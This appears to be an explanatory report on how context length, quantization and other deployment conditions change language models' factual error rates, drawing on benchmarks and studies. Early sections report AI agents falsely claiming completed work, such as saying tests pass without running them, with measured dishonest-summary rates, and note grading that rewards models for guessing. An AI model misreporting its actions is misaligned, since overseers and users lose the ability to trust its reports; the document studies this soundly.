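# How deployment conditions change a language model's factual reliability

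## What is factual reliability, and which conditions can change it?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. During training on a very large body of text, the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its predictions) come to encode a lot of information about the world, along with grammar and style. Companies then use the trained model in chatbots, in software that answers questions about a firm's own documents, and in agents that carry out long tasks by themselves.

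Factual reliability is how often a model's factual statements are true, or supported by the material given to the model, under stated conditions. A deployment condition is any feature of how people run or use a model that can change while the trained model stays the same. Developers usually measure reliability with short questions and default settings. The measured error rate may not apply when users give the model a four-hundred-page contract, or use a version that a company has compressed to save money. How much the error rate changes depends partly on what counts as an error.

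### Three kinds of falsehood

People use the word "hallucination" for almost any false output. It covers at least three kinds of failure, and a model can be good at avoiding one but bad at avoiding another.

The most familiar factual error is a false statement about the world that a model makes from memory. For example, a lawyer asks a chatbot for precedents, and it supplies a case name, court and year that look like a citation but match no real case. This is a fabrication, meaning a specific fact that neither the world, the supplied text nor a tool result supports. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) reports that a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving such citations by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. One sanctions order, against attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight invented quotations, exceeded $110,000.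 The tracker's count isn't an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings lawyers drafted with AI over the same year without trouble.

A model can also make statements that the documents it is given do not support. Suppose a lease names no guarantor, a user asks who the guarantor is, and the model gives a name. Even if the name happened to be right, the lease would not support it. Grounding means answering correctly from supplied documents or tool results. Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested it by generating documents from a database of made-up facts, so that a program could check every answer. Some questions were traps that asked about entities absent from all the documents or details missing from a particular one. With about 32,000 tokens of documents, two open models, Qwen3 Coder 480B and Qwen3 235B, had nearly the same overall accuracy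 (89.8% and 89.3%), but they fabricated answers to 15% and 23% of the trap questions. The ability to find facts in documents seems to be separate from the ability to avoid inventing missing ones.

The remaining kind is a false report of what a tool returned or what the model itself did. A tool is an outside program, such as a search engine or a code runner, that returns its output to the model as text. A coding agent makes a false report if it says "all tests pass" without having run any. The session log is enough to check such a report, because it records what the model did and what its tools returned. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes safety tests of that model, counts final messages with false claims about completed actions, tool access, verification or ongoing background work. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misreported four times as often as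 Astra, on tasks that OpenAI chose because they tend to provoke misreporting. Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), drawing on Anthropic's system card, reports a larger difference between two Anthropic models, giving dishonest code summary rates of 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### The choice of denominator

A model abstains when it declines to answer or responds that the information is missing. If a model answers 70 of 100 test questions correctly, answers 10 wrongly, and abstains on 20, its accuracy is 70%. Its error rate is 10% of all questions, or 12.5% of the 80 it attempted.

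*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a widely used test of 6,000 questions on 42 topics, which the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis runs. It is meant to measure both what a model can recall and how well it recognises the gaps in its knowledge. Its "hallucination rate" uses another denominator: of the questions a model failed to answer correctly, it is the share that the model answered wrongly instead of abstaining, as the blog post *Bigger models are not the way* (2026) explains. For the model above, that is 10 out of 30, or 33%. The test also has a net score from −100 to 100, which adds a point for a right answer, subtracts one for a wrong answer and ignores abstentions.

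Now suppose the same model stopped abstaining and guessed on those 20 questions, getting 5 right and 15 wrong.

| Measure | Abstains on 20 | Guesses on all 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 70% | 75% |
| Errors, share of questions | 10% | 25% |
| Errors, share of attempted answers | 12.5% | 25% |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | 33% | 100% |
| Net score | 60 | 50 |

When grading counts only accuracy, a model that guesses when unsure outscores one that abstains. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that this kind of grading is a major reason errors persist, because guessing can only help when a wrong answer is penalized no more than an abstention, and developers end up optimizing models to be good test-takers. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses *c* points and an abstention earns nothing, then a model with probability *p* of being right gains *p* − *c*(1 − *p*)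 on average by answering, which is positive only when *p* is above *c*/(1 + *c*). This threshold is zero with no penalty and one half with a penalty of one point.

Artificial Analysis (2026) has moved partly in this direction. The version of its composite index launched in October gives AA-Omniscience accuracy 10% of the weight and avoiding hallucination a separate 5%. If the second component is 100% minus the hallucination rate, the guesser in the table would gain half a point on the index for accuracy and lose about 3.3 points for hallucination.

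For longer answers, the error rate also depends on whether one counts claims or whole responses. Aigazine, summarising OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.2 Thinking, reports that 0.8% of its claims were incorrect, while 5.8% of its responses contained at least one major error. These figures are closer than they look, because if each claim independently had a 0.8% chance of being false, a response with seven or eight claims would contain a false one about 6% of the time. The choice of unit also affects how large an improvement appears. Compared with GPT-5.1 Thinking, the share of incorrect claims fell by almost half (from 1.5%), and the share of responses with a major error fell by about a third (from 8.8%).

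A condition can raise a model's error rate either by making it get facts wrong that it would otherwise get right, or by making it answer questions on which it would otherwise have abstained. Accuracy alone can't distinguish a wrong answer from an abstention, so studies that report correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately are more useful.

### How a factuality test differs from use

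In a standard test of recall, the tester sends the model one short question with a single checkable answer, perhaps with a line of formatting instructions. The model runs at its developer's recommended settings, including a level of reasoning effort (how much text the model may write to work through the question before it answers). The tester turns tools off because, with web search on, the test would mainly measure whether the model can find and read a good source. A grader, now usually another language model, compares the answer with the answer key and marks it correct, wrong or not attempted.

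Small differences between test results are often noise. Roig ran one model on two identical servers, with the same prompts and settings, and got fabrication rates of 24.0% and 21.6%. If changing a deployment condition appears to shift the rate by two points, that shift could therefore be noise. Running each question more times reduces the uncertainty. In Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1* (2026), going from 10 to 25 runs per question on a long-document test narrowed the average 95% confidence interval from ±4.7 points to ±2.6. The firm also had to correct the answer keys of two questions, and more runs would not fix that kind of mistake.

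Six conditions commonly differ between a test like this and real use.

- Context length is the number of tokens the model has in front of it when it writes an answer, counting instructions, earlier conversation and documents. A test question may take fifty tokens. Claude Fable 5.2 accepts up to a million, according to TrustList's *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).
- Precision is the number of bits used to store each weight. Quantization means storing the weights with fewer bits, which saves memory and cost and rounds each number a little.
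- Sampling is the procedure for choosing each next token from the probabilities that the model computes. Its main setting is temperature, which controls how much chance enters the choice. At zero the most probable token always wins.
- The system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator of a service places before the user's conversation. It may set a tone or a persona, restrict the topics, or tell the model how to treat uncertainty.
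- Tools may work or fail. A failure can be signalled, meaning that the tool reports an error, or unsignalled, meaning that the result looks like success but contains no usable data.
- The number of steps is how many times a model goes round the agent loop, the repeated cycle of acting, reading the result and deciding what to do next. A test question takes one step and an agent's task can take hundreds.

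This report does not count hardware as a seventh condition because there is decent evidence that it matters little. Roig ran seven models on both Nvidia and AMD chips, and overall accuracy differed by less than one percentage point. The software that serves the model may matter more. At temperature zero, DeepSeek V3.1, which was not among the seven, fabricated answers to 14.4% of trap questions on the AMD machines and 6.4% on the Nvidia ones. Roig suspects that different versions of the serving software caused the difference.

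Users often can't see these choices. When Artificial Analysis tested 103 endpoints (paid services that run open models for others), 24 scored statistically significantly lower than the firm's own copy of the same model. Possible causes include quantization, the provider's own low-level code, caps on output length and bugs. The tests cover tool calling, scientific reasoning and recall from long documents, so they show that a provider's version can perform worse than the firm's copy, but they don't measure how many more false statements it makes.

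These conditions also occur together in deployment, but most experiments change only one at a time. For example, an agent may run on a quantized model with a long system prompt, while its context grows with every step because each tool result is added to it.

### Where the leading models stand

Published scores for the leading models come from different question sets with different denominators, and they can't be put in one ranking.

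OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors. It measured how often a response contained any error and how often it repeated the flagged error. OpenAI reports that Astra made "substantially fewer factual errors" than GPT-5.6 Sol, with the largest gains at very low reasoning settings, but it gives the rates only in a chart. In the factuality section, OpenAI does not state whether the model could browse the web, what system prompt it had or how its answers were sampled. OpenAI warns that the error rates should be much higher than in production traffic (real users' conversations and tasks) because it chose conversations prone to error. This selection may also exaggerate Astra's improvement, because if some of the flagged conversations came from Sol's users, the set includes questions chosen because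 Sol had failed them.

The company's false-report tests differ more clearly from actual use, because OpenAI ran them without the standard developer prompt that its own products include to discourage false reports. Fortune (2026) quotes a disclaimer in Astra's launch post that its scores are "the maximum at any effort", so a user who stays at one reasoning-effort setting may not get the best result on every test. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Fortune that the system card does not always properly explain how OpenAI performed its evaluations.

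*Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, gives the company's figures from April 2026. The model answered 60.1% of questions correctly on a hard set called 100Q-Hard and was unsure on 12.9%. The other 27% were wrong, which is 31% of attempted answers. It got 70.2% right on SimpleQA Verified, a Google set derived from an earlier OpenAI one, and 70.8% on AA-Omniscience. These scores are too old to represent Claude Fable 5.2, which came out on 9 November after several intermediate releases. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a separate honesty section in the newer model's card. Fable 5.2 runs with high effort by default and its thinking mode always on, so an ordinary user's error rate would reflect those settings.

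Voss reports an independent figure for Gemini 4 Carbon, a Google model not yet released at the time. In November 2026 it had a hallucination rate of 4.2% on AA-Omniscience v1.1, the lowest of any model that answered at least 45% of the questions correctly. If v1.1 keeps the test's usual denominator, Carbon answered wrongly on 4.2% of the questions it didn't get right and abstained on the rest, so the rate is not the share of its answers that were false. Since it got at least 45% right, its wrong answers would then be at most about 2.3% of all questions. The figure sets no minimum for other questions or other conditions, so Voss goes too far in calling it an error floor for any production deployment.

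Other models scored very differently on the same measure in June. *Bigger models are not the way* lists hallucination rates of 28% for GLM-5.2, 36% for Claude Opus 4.8, 48% for Claude Fable 5, 86% for GPT-5.5 and 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and revised faulty ones, so the June rates can't be compared directly with Carbon's. Still, the June rates vary widely because the models differ in how often they abstain when they lack the answer. DeepSeek V4 Pro abstained in about 6% of those cases.

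## Do models make more factual errors when they read longer inputs?

Models usually make more factual errors when they read longer inputs, but the size of the effect varies widely between models. One open model invented answers to 7% of trap questions when given 32,000 tokens of documents, and to about 70% when given 200,000. Several stronger models from 2026 look up simple facts almost perfectly in inputs up to at least 64,000 tokens long. On longer inputs, their most common failure is to report that they can't find information that is present.

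### How attention spreads over a long input

A language model generates each token by drawing on earlier tokens through a process called attention. The model computes a score for each earlier token, with higher scores for tokens that are more relevant at that point. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. This makes the weights positive and ensures they add up to one. The output is a weighted average of the information held at each token. The model repeats this process in parallel units called heads and across dozens of layers.

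The weights add up to one, so a larger weight on one token leaves less for the others. Suppose one relevant token scores 8 points above the others, which all score the same. With n tokens, the relevant one gets a weight of e^8/(e^8 + n − 1), where e^8 is about 2,981.

| Tokens in the context | Weight of the relevant token |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | 0.23 |
| 100,000 | 0.03 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.003 |

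The relevant token matches as well as before, but it gets less weight because there are more irrelevant tokens, an effect researchers call attention dilution. Keeping the weight at 0.75 with 100,000 tokens would take a score gap of about 12.6, and each further tenfold increase in length adds about 2.3. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives this logarithmic growth in the required gap for softmax in general. It also analyses a replacement for softmax that can give irrelevant tokens a weight of exactly zero. With that replacement, the required gap doesn't grow with length as long as the number of relevant tokens stays fixed.

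The gap between scores needs to grow only logarithmically with input length, but models can't keep increasing it indefinitely. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that if the scores stay within fixed bounds, the weights must spread out as the input grows. The scores of a standard model with a finite vocabulary are bounded in this way. However, the proof applies only to sufficiently long inputs, which could be longer than anyone uses.

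Unlike in the toy example, real scores are unequal. Many irrelevant tokens score far below the relevant one, which reduces dilution, while a few score nearly as high, which makes it worse. *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling* (2023) notes that dilution may not change a layer's output, because models contain a normalisation step that rescales signals and can strengthen a faint one. However, *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a second kind of dilution, which happens across layers. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so an early layer's contribution makes up a shrinking share of what later layers read, and evidence from far back in the text usually enters early. The formula therefore shows how dilution could cause errors, but it can't predict an error rate.

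Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, measured dilution directly. They trained a small model, with 0.6 billion weights, to name the document that answers a query. They gave it 256 documents at a time in training and up to 10,000, or about a million tokens, in testing. In one layer, the right document's share of the attention output fell from 0.91 to 0.01 as the collection grew. On a set of web search queries, the model picked the right document 95.8% of the time from 500 documents and 0.2% of the time from 10,000. Individual attention heads still gave the right document the top score more often than the model named it, so some of the information was present in the model but didn't reach its answer. When they scaled up the attention scores with the number of documents and let some layers attend to only a selection of the documents,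 accuracy at 10,000 documents rose to 20%.

This is good evidence that dilution hurt the model, but dilution wasn't the main problem. Gollapudi and colleagues also tested an ordinary search model, which scores each document separately, so dilution between documents can't affect it. Its accuracy fell from 95.5% to 20.2% over the same range, presumably because the larger collections held many more near-misses. By that comparison, dilution accounts for only about 20 of the 95 points the language model lost.

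### Fabrication at 32,000, 128,000 and 200,000 tokens

Roig's study of invented answers, whose 32,000-token results appear in the previous section, also tested longer inputs. Roig used templates, not a language model, to turn the database of made-up facts into documents, and so could produce as much text as needed. Roig tested 35 open models with 32,000 tokens of documents, 26 of them with 128,000 and 11 with 200,000.

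The table shows how often some of these models invented answers to trap questions, which ask for something the documents don't contain. Each figure is the model's lowest rate across four temperatures, so a user with another setting may see a higher rate.

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GLM 4.5 | 1.2% | 3.2% | – |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.0% | 8.0% | 10.3% |
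| GLM 4.6 | 7.0% | 13.8% | 69.5% |
| GLM 4.7 | 16.3% | 10.4% | 46.7% |
| Qwen3 4B (2507) | 25.3% | 29.8% | 26.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 40.0% | 32.2% | – |

The lowest error rate at any length was GLM 4.5's 1.19% at 32,000 tokens, and at 200,000 tokens every model's rate was at least 10%. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next were level at 32,000 tokens but 59 percentage points apart at 200,000, so a test at the shorter length would not have helped a buyer choose between them for long documents. GLM 4.7's error rate made a similar jump between 128,000 and 200,000 tokens, probably for the same reason as GLM 4.6's.

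The claim that no model stays below 10% is weaker than it sounds, because Roig tested each model only at lengths it natively supports, which left fewer models at longer lengths. Of the five models under 10% at 128,000 tokens, only Qwen3 Next was also tested at 200,000, where it was a quarter of a point over 10%. GLM 4.5, the best model at both shorter lengths, has no result at 200,000.

Comparing each model with itself at different lengths avoids this problem. Of the 26 models tested at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 fabricated more at the longer length and seven fabricated less, with a median change of +3.8 points. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more there than at 32,000, by a median of 9.6 points. Some of the smaller changes could be noise, since one model's results differed by 2.4 points between two identical servers, but the overall direction is clear. The typical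 rise is much smaller than GLM 4.6's.

The models whose fabrication rate fell were mostly weak ones. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 4.0 H Small each fabricated about eight points less at 128,000 tokens, but each also lost about ten points of overall accuracy, so longer inputs hardly made them more reliable. Llama 3.2 1B's rate fell the most, from 47% to 28%, but it answered under 30% of all questions correctly at either length. The rates of two Qwen models fell so little that the change may not be meaningful. GLM 4.7, a fairly strong model, improved at 128,000 tokens but got far worse on even longer inputs.

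These rates also may not apply to every firm. Documents made from templates look alike, so a longer input contains more documents that a model could confuse with the right one. A firm with thousands of standard contracts has much the same problem, but a firm with a varied archive may see a smaller effect.

The other reason is that the fabrication rate on trap questions differs from the rate on ordinary ones. Suppose one real question in 20 asks for something the documents lack. A model that fabricates on 10% of those would invent an answer to 0.5% of all questions, and one that fabricates on 70% would do so for 3.5%. Models also make errors on ordinary questions, and these increase with length too. Between 32,000 and 200,000 tokens, the accuracy of Qwen3 Coder 480B fell from 93% to 82% on questions about a single document, and from 93% to 61% on questions that combine several. Some of the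 larger drop comes from the task getting harder, because a question like "how many of these contracts expire this year?" involves more contracts when the input is longer.

### Is length itself to blame?

To isolate the effect of input length, Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) kept the question the same and changed only the amount of other text. It tested 18 models that were current in mid-2025. In the main test, the model had to answer a question using a single sentence placed somewhere in a long run of essays or scientific papers. All the models got worse as the surrounding text grew. They declined faster when the question and the answer sentence were less similar in meaning, even though the better models could answer the same questions in short inputs.

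One possible cause is the sentence's position in the input. *FocuSFT* (2026) describes a well-known bias in which models attend more to the beginning and end of a text, whatever those parts contain, and so can miss a fact in the middle. Models also use the first few tokens as "sinks" that absorb spare attention. After standard fine-tuning, the model in that study gave only 13.5% of its attention to the content of a 4,096-token sample, which is short by current standards. Moving the fact would fix a position problem without shortening the input, so position is a separate problem from dilution. Position doesn't seem to explain Chroma's main result, since Chroma tried 11 positions and found no notable difference between them. But in another Chroma test, where models had to copy out a long run of repeated words containing one odd word, they placed the odd word more accurately when it came early.

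Distractors, passages that resemble the answer but aren't it, matter more. For example, when Chroma asked models for the best writing advice from a college classmate, a distractor might give advice from a college professor. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the loss grew as inputs got longer. The Claude models of the time tended to respond that they found no answer, while the GPT models often gave a confident wrong one. All 18 models did better when Chroma shuffled the sentences of the surrounding essays than when it left the essays intact. Simple dilution can't explain this, because shuffling doesn't change the number of tokens.

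Irrelevant text can also cause errors without making the input much longer. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on processing a long series of records while keeping a running count. Adding a block of irrelevant text before each record made the count go wrong in all 20 runs, compared with none without it. A quarter of the way through a run, the added text made the typical prompt only about 800 tokens longer. The text had little or no effect on how well the model processed each record.

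Chroma's most realistic test used 306 questions about the history of a user's chats. Models received either the full history, about 113,000 tokens, or only the relevant parts, about 300 tokens. Every model did better with the short version. The Claude models had the largest gap, and much of it came from declining to answer. For example, Claude Sonnet 4 responded that the chat history didn't give the dates of two events, when it did.

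Chroma makes a database for retrieving passages, so it benefits if customers believe that long inputs are unreliable. It has published its code, so others can check its work, but it presents most of its results as charts, which makes the size of the decline hard to state. Academic studies using other methods also found a decline.

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tried to isolate the effect of length. They took short problems in arithmetic, coding and multiple-choice knowledge, and put filler between the information and the question. To check that the models could still find the problem, they also asked them to recite it word for word. With about 30,000 tokens of input, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy on them was 24% lower than with the short version.

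Accuracy still fell when the filler was blank space, which contains almost nothing to distract a model. It also fell when Du and colleagues masked the filler so that the model could give it no attention, which rules out dilution as the cause in that test. With 30,000 masked tokens, Llama's accuracy fell from 97% to 47% at adding up three listed numbers and from 63% to 42% on the multiple-choice questions. Distance between the information and the question can't be the only cause either, because accuracy fell by up to 20 points even when the blank space came first and the information and question were next to each other at the end. Du and colleagues connect the effect to a positional bias that models pick up in training.

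This is the cleanest evidence that length alone can cause errors, but it comes mainly from two small models released in 2024. Two commercial models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0, were much less affected. With 30,000 tokens of blank space, GPT-4o still added up the numbers perfectly and lost 1 point on the multiple-choice questions and 7 on school mathematics. Gemini 2.0 lost about 4 points on the multiple-choice questions and gained 6 on mathematics. A Claude model lost 68 points on the multiple-choice questions but only 6 on mathematics. But all its figures for two of the tasks are identical, which suggests a mistake in the published table. The tasks also count wrong answers of all kinds, including reasoning mistakes, so they don't show how often a model would invent a fact.

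These experiments suggest that dilution is one of several causes. Similar passages cause much of the accuracy loss in realistic documents, and small models lose accuracy on longer inputs even when neither similar passages nor dilution can contribute.

### How the stronger models of 2026 behave

In *Prompt Design at Scale*, Eliav (2026) describes a July 2026 test that counted wrong answers separately from abstentions. Eliav generated a fictional encyclopedia of 8,780 star systems, guilds and creatures, and gave models slices of it from about 2,000 to 512,000 tokens long. Eliav tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash at every length, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and two open Qwen models up to 128,000 tokens. Some questions asked for a fact in the text, some for a fact the text never gives, and some asked the model to confirm a false statement. Each length had its own questions, but Eliav also asked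 the same 20 questions at every length to check that new questions weren't causing the changes in results.

Every model recalled at least 98% of the facts from inputs of up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, Gemini 3.5 Flash was right at least 93% of the time, while Sonnet 5 was right 67% to 87% of the time, depending on how Eliav had formatted the text. Format mattered even more for Haiku, which at the 128,000-token size recalled 82% to 87% of the facts from three of the formats but only 38% from plain text. Plain text was the shortest of the four formats, so the number of tokens can't fully explain the errors.

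No model invented an answer in any of the 5,760 responses to questions about missing facts. Models abstained more often as inputs grew longer. When a question contained a false statement, Sonnet 5 declined to answer 15% of the time with 2,000 tokens of input and 79% of the time with 512,000. Haiku's rate rose from 0% to 90% by 128,000 tokens, and Gemini's rose from almost nothing to 25% by 512,000. Abstention also explains most of Sonnet 5's lost recall. In one of its two worst formats at 512,000 tokens, it failed on 20 of 60 attempts, and in three quarters of those failures it responded that it had insufficient information. About five of the 60 answers were therefore wrong, an error rate of 8% rather than the 33% that accuracy alone would suggest.

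The zero is somewhat suspect because, as Eliav notes, a model that declines to answer everything would also get a perfect score on questions about missing facts, and some of these models often declined. The 5,760 responses also come from only 120 different questions, repeated across models, formats and runs.

It is also hard to reconcile with Roig's results, in which even the best open model invented answers to 3% of trap questions at 128,000 tokens. The difference isn't explained by commercial models being better, since the two open Qwen models also scored zero. The Qwen models may be better trained than Roig's, or Eliav's questions may have been easier to decline. Eliav's questions are about a missing detail of something the text describes, while some of Roig's are about things that don't exist. Testing the same models on both sets of questions would help to distinguish these explanations.

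An abstention can do harm when the input contains the answer, though it is normally safer than an invented answer. If a lawyer asks about the termination clause in a long contract and the model responds that there isn't one, the model has made a false statement about the contract, even if a test would score the response as an abstention. If such responses count as false statements, these models do make more of them when they read longer inputs.

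*Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested GPT 5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, among others, on artificial tasks with inputs of 128,000 tokens. Several models did well on the simplest versions, but performance dropped sharply for all of them as the tasks got harder at the same length. Saying that a model can handle 128,000 tokens is therefore not very informative unless the task is specified.

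Models also tend to get worse at detecting errors as texts get longer. *LongNovel* (2026) found this in both commercial and open models that were asked to judge whether summaries of novels contained hallucinations. In some cases, the models failed to follow instructions and wrote a new summary instead of judging the one they were given. The test doesn't measure how often models write false summaries themselves, but it suggests that developers can't count on a second model to catch the first model's errors in very long documents.

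The decline persists in models from 2026, but for simple lookups it starts at longer inputs than before, and more of it comes from models abstaining. All of these models are older than Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so the lengths at which the decline starts may well have changed again. Eliav expects the general pattern to carry over to other models better than the specific thresholds.

### Reading everything or only the relevant passages

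The usual alternative to a long input is retrieval, where a search step picks out the passages that seem relevant and the model reads only those. Chroma's comparison of 300-token and 113,000-token inputs shows how much retrieval could help at best, because people had already marked the relevant parts, and a real search would sometimes miss them.

A model can also select the relevant parts of a long input itself. Du and colleagues had models copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a fresh context containing only that copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler in the input, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy on school mathematics from 36% to 67%. GPT-4o, which had less room to improve, gained up to about 4 points on questions about sets of documents.

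Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026) made the comparison with newer models in *You don't need long context*. Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT 5.6 Sol either received the whole input or worked as an agent that could search the files and read short extracts, with a limit on how much it held in context at once. The table shows their results on three sets of questions about long documents, using the best limit they tried.

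| Test | Model | Whole input | Selective reading |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AA-LCR | Claude Opus 4.5 | 65% | 84% |
| AA-LCR | GPT 5.6 Sol | 82% | 83% |
| LOONG (average score) | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1 | 80.2 |
| LOONG (average score) | GPT 5.6 Sol | 79.3 | 84.6 |
| LongBench v2 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 68.0% | 67.6% |
| LongBench v2 | GPT 5.6 Sol | 70.8% | 72.6% |

AA-LCR looks like the cleanest of these. It has 100 questions about sets of real documents that average about 100,000 tokens. Selective reading raised Opus 4.5's score by 19 points and GPT 5.6 Sol's by one, so reading the whole input barely lowered the newer model's score at this length.

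Even the gain for Opus may have little to do with input length. Belcak and colleagues report that on AA-LCR, the models wrote fewer than 500 tokens per question when they had the whole input and about 3,000 when they read selectively. LOONG has the same imbalance. Selective reading therefore gave the models much more room to work through each question, which usually helps by itself. On LongBench v2, where Opus wrote about the same amount in both conditions, its accuracy was also nearly the same.

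Belcak and colleagues also report much larger gains on tests that hide facts in very long texts, including a rise from 62.5% to 95.7% for Opus on the RULER test. These gains are probably weak evidence about how well models read, because the models seem not to have received all the text. Opus 4.5 can hold 200,000 tokens, and the RULER inputs started at 256,000, so the model can't have seen the whole input in the condition meant to provide it. On a similar test with inputs of up to a million tokens, the reported totals average only about 131,000 tokens per question.

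Few of these studies count fabrications separately. *When Context Overwhelms* (2026) reports hallucination rates of 12.3% with long inputs and 10.3% with retrieval for one reasoning model, K2-Think-v2, on questions that require facts from more than one article. The difference is small, and it is weak evidence that longer inputs cause more fabrications, because the model scored very badly on the study's accuracy measures in every condition.

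Retrieval works less well when the answer depends on a whole text. On questions about complete stories, the same study found that answers based on retrieved passages matched the reference answers less closely than answers based on long inputs, though both scored very low. In *LongNovel*, DeepSeek-V3 with retrieval fell to 53% accuracy at 64,000 tokens when judging summaries. A model can use a few passages to find that a summary gets one scene wrong, but it would need the whole book to confirm that an event never happens.

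Retrieval can also lead to fabricated answers, a problem that accuracy scores can hide. When the search misses the right passage, an ordinary question becomes a trap question, because the model's input doesn't contain the answer. A model that abstains is only less useful. But the median model in Roig's study fabricated answers to a quarter of trap questions even at 32,000 tokens, and a model with that rate will give false answers after many missed searches.

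## Does compressing a model make it forget facts?

A model compressed from 16 bits per weight to 8 usually keeps almost all of its facts. At 4 bits, most models lose one to three percentage points of accuracy on factual questions, and with fewer bits they lose far more. A few large failures, some of them at 8 bits, don't show up in these averages.

### How quantization rounds the weights

Developers usually release a model's weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest value on a coarser scale. Suppose the weights in one part of a model lie between −0.8 and 0.8. Four bits allow 16 codes, and a simple scheme uses 15 of them, the whole numbers from −7 to 7. Each step is 0.8/7, or about 0.114. A weight of 0.30 is 2.6 steps, which rounds to 3, so the model uses 0.343 instead. With 8 bits, the codes run from −127 to 127 and each step is about 0.0063. The same weight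 is 47.6 steps, which rounds to 48 and gives 0.302. The error is 14% of the weight at 4 bits and less than 1% at 8 bits.

*One Model, Two Precisions* (Khan and T, 2026) uses a slightly different rounding scheme, which spreads all 16 values evenly between the smallest and largest weight and would turn 0.30 into 0.267. In either scheme, one unusually large weight makes the steps bigger for every weight that shares its scale. If the largest weight in the example were 8 instead of 0.8, each 4-bit step would be 1.14 and 0.30 would become zero. Quantizers therefore split the weights into small groups, often of 128, and give each group its own scale.

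The studies below use these formats and methods:

- INT8 stores each weight as one of 256 evenly spaced values.
- FP8 is an 8-bit floating-point format, with values that lie closer together near zero. The versions tested also round the activations, the intermediate numbers that a model computes as it runs.
- SmoothQuant evens out extreme activations, then rounds both weights and activations to 8 bits.
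- GPTQ rounds the weights one layer at a time, to 4 or 8 bits, using an estimate of how much each rounding error affects the layer's output.
- AWQ looks for the weights that multiply the largest activations and rescales them so that they lose less precision. It normally uses 4 bits.
- NF4 is a 4-bit format with unevenly spaced values that suit the bell-shaped distribution of typical weights. A popular software library, bitsandbytes, applies it while loading a model.

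The savings are large. Llama 3.1 405B takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits, 405 at 8 and about 203 at 4.

### Factual recall at 8 bits and 4 bits

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested recall most directly, in *Through a Compressed Lens*. They asked four sizes of Qwen2.5 to complete 9,696 facts, such as the continent a landmark is on or the father of a named person. The table shows the percentage each version got right.

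| Model | Full precision | 8-bit GPTQ | 4-bit GPTQ | 4-bit AWQ | 4-bit bitsandbytes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.3 | 63.2 | 60.1 | 60.6 | 60.7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 73.1 | 73.0 | 25.2 | 70.6 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 72.5 | 72.4 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 70.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 78.3 | 78.3 | 76.8 | 76.7 | 76.8 |

None of the 8-bit versions, including a second set made with bitsandbytes, lost more than a quarter of a point. Eleven of the twelve 4-bit versions lost between 1.0 and 3.2 points.

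The other one, the 14B model with 4-bit GPTQ, fell from 73% to 25%. It's unlikely that it really forgot two thirds of what it knew. On another set of factual questions in the same study, it scored 32% against 35% for the original on one kind of question, and 45% against 40% on another. A fault in that one run, or in how this version formatted its answers, seems more likely. (The second set has an oddity of its own, since the 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes versions of three models have identical scores.)

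Lee, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Trade-Offs*, tested a wider range of models, from 1 billion to 405 billion weights. One of their 13 tests was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that mixes knowledge with reasoning. For the Llama 3 models up to 70B, FP8 changed the MMLU score by less than half a point. At 4 bits, the loss was about 5 points for the 1B model, 1 to 2 points for the 3B and 8B models, and at most 1 point for the 70B model. The 405B model apparently gained almost 2 points from each of FP8, GPTQ and AWQ. The 16-bit score was probably too low, because rounding the weights can't add knowledge or reasoning ability.

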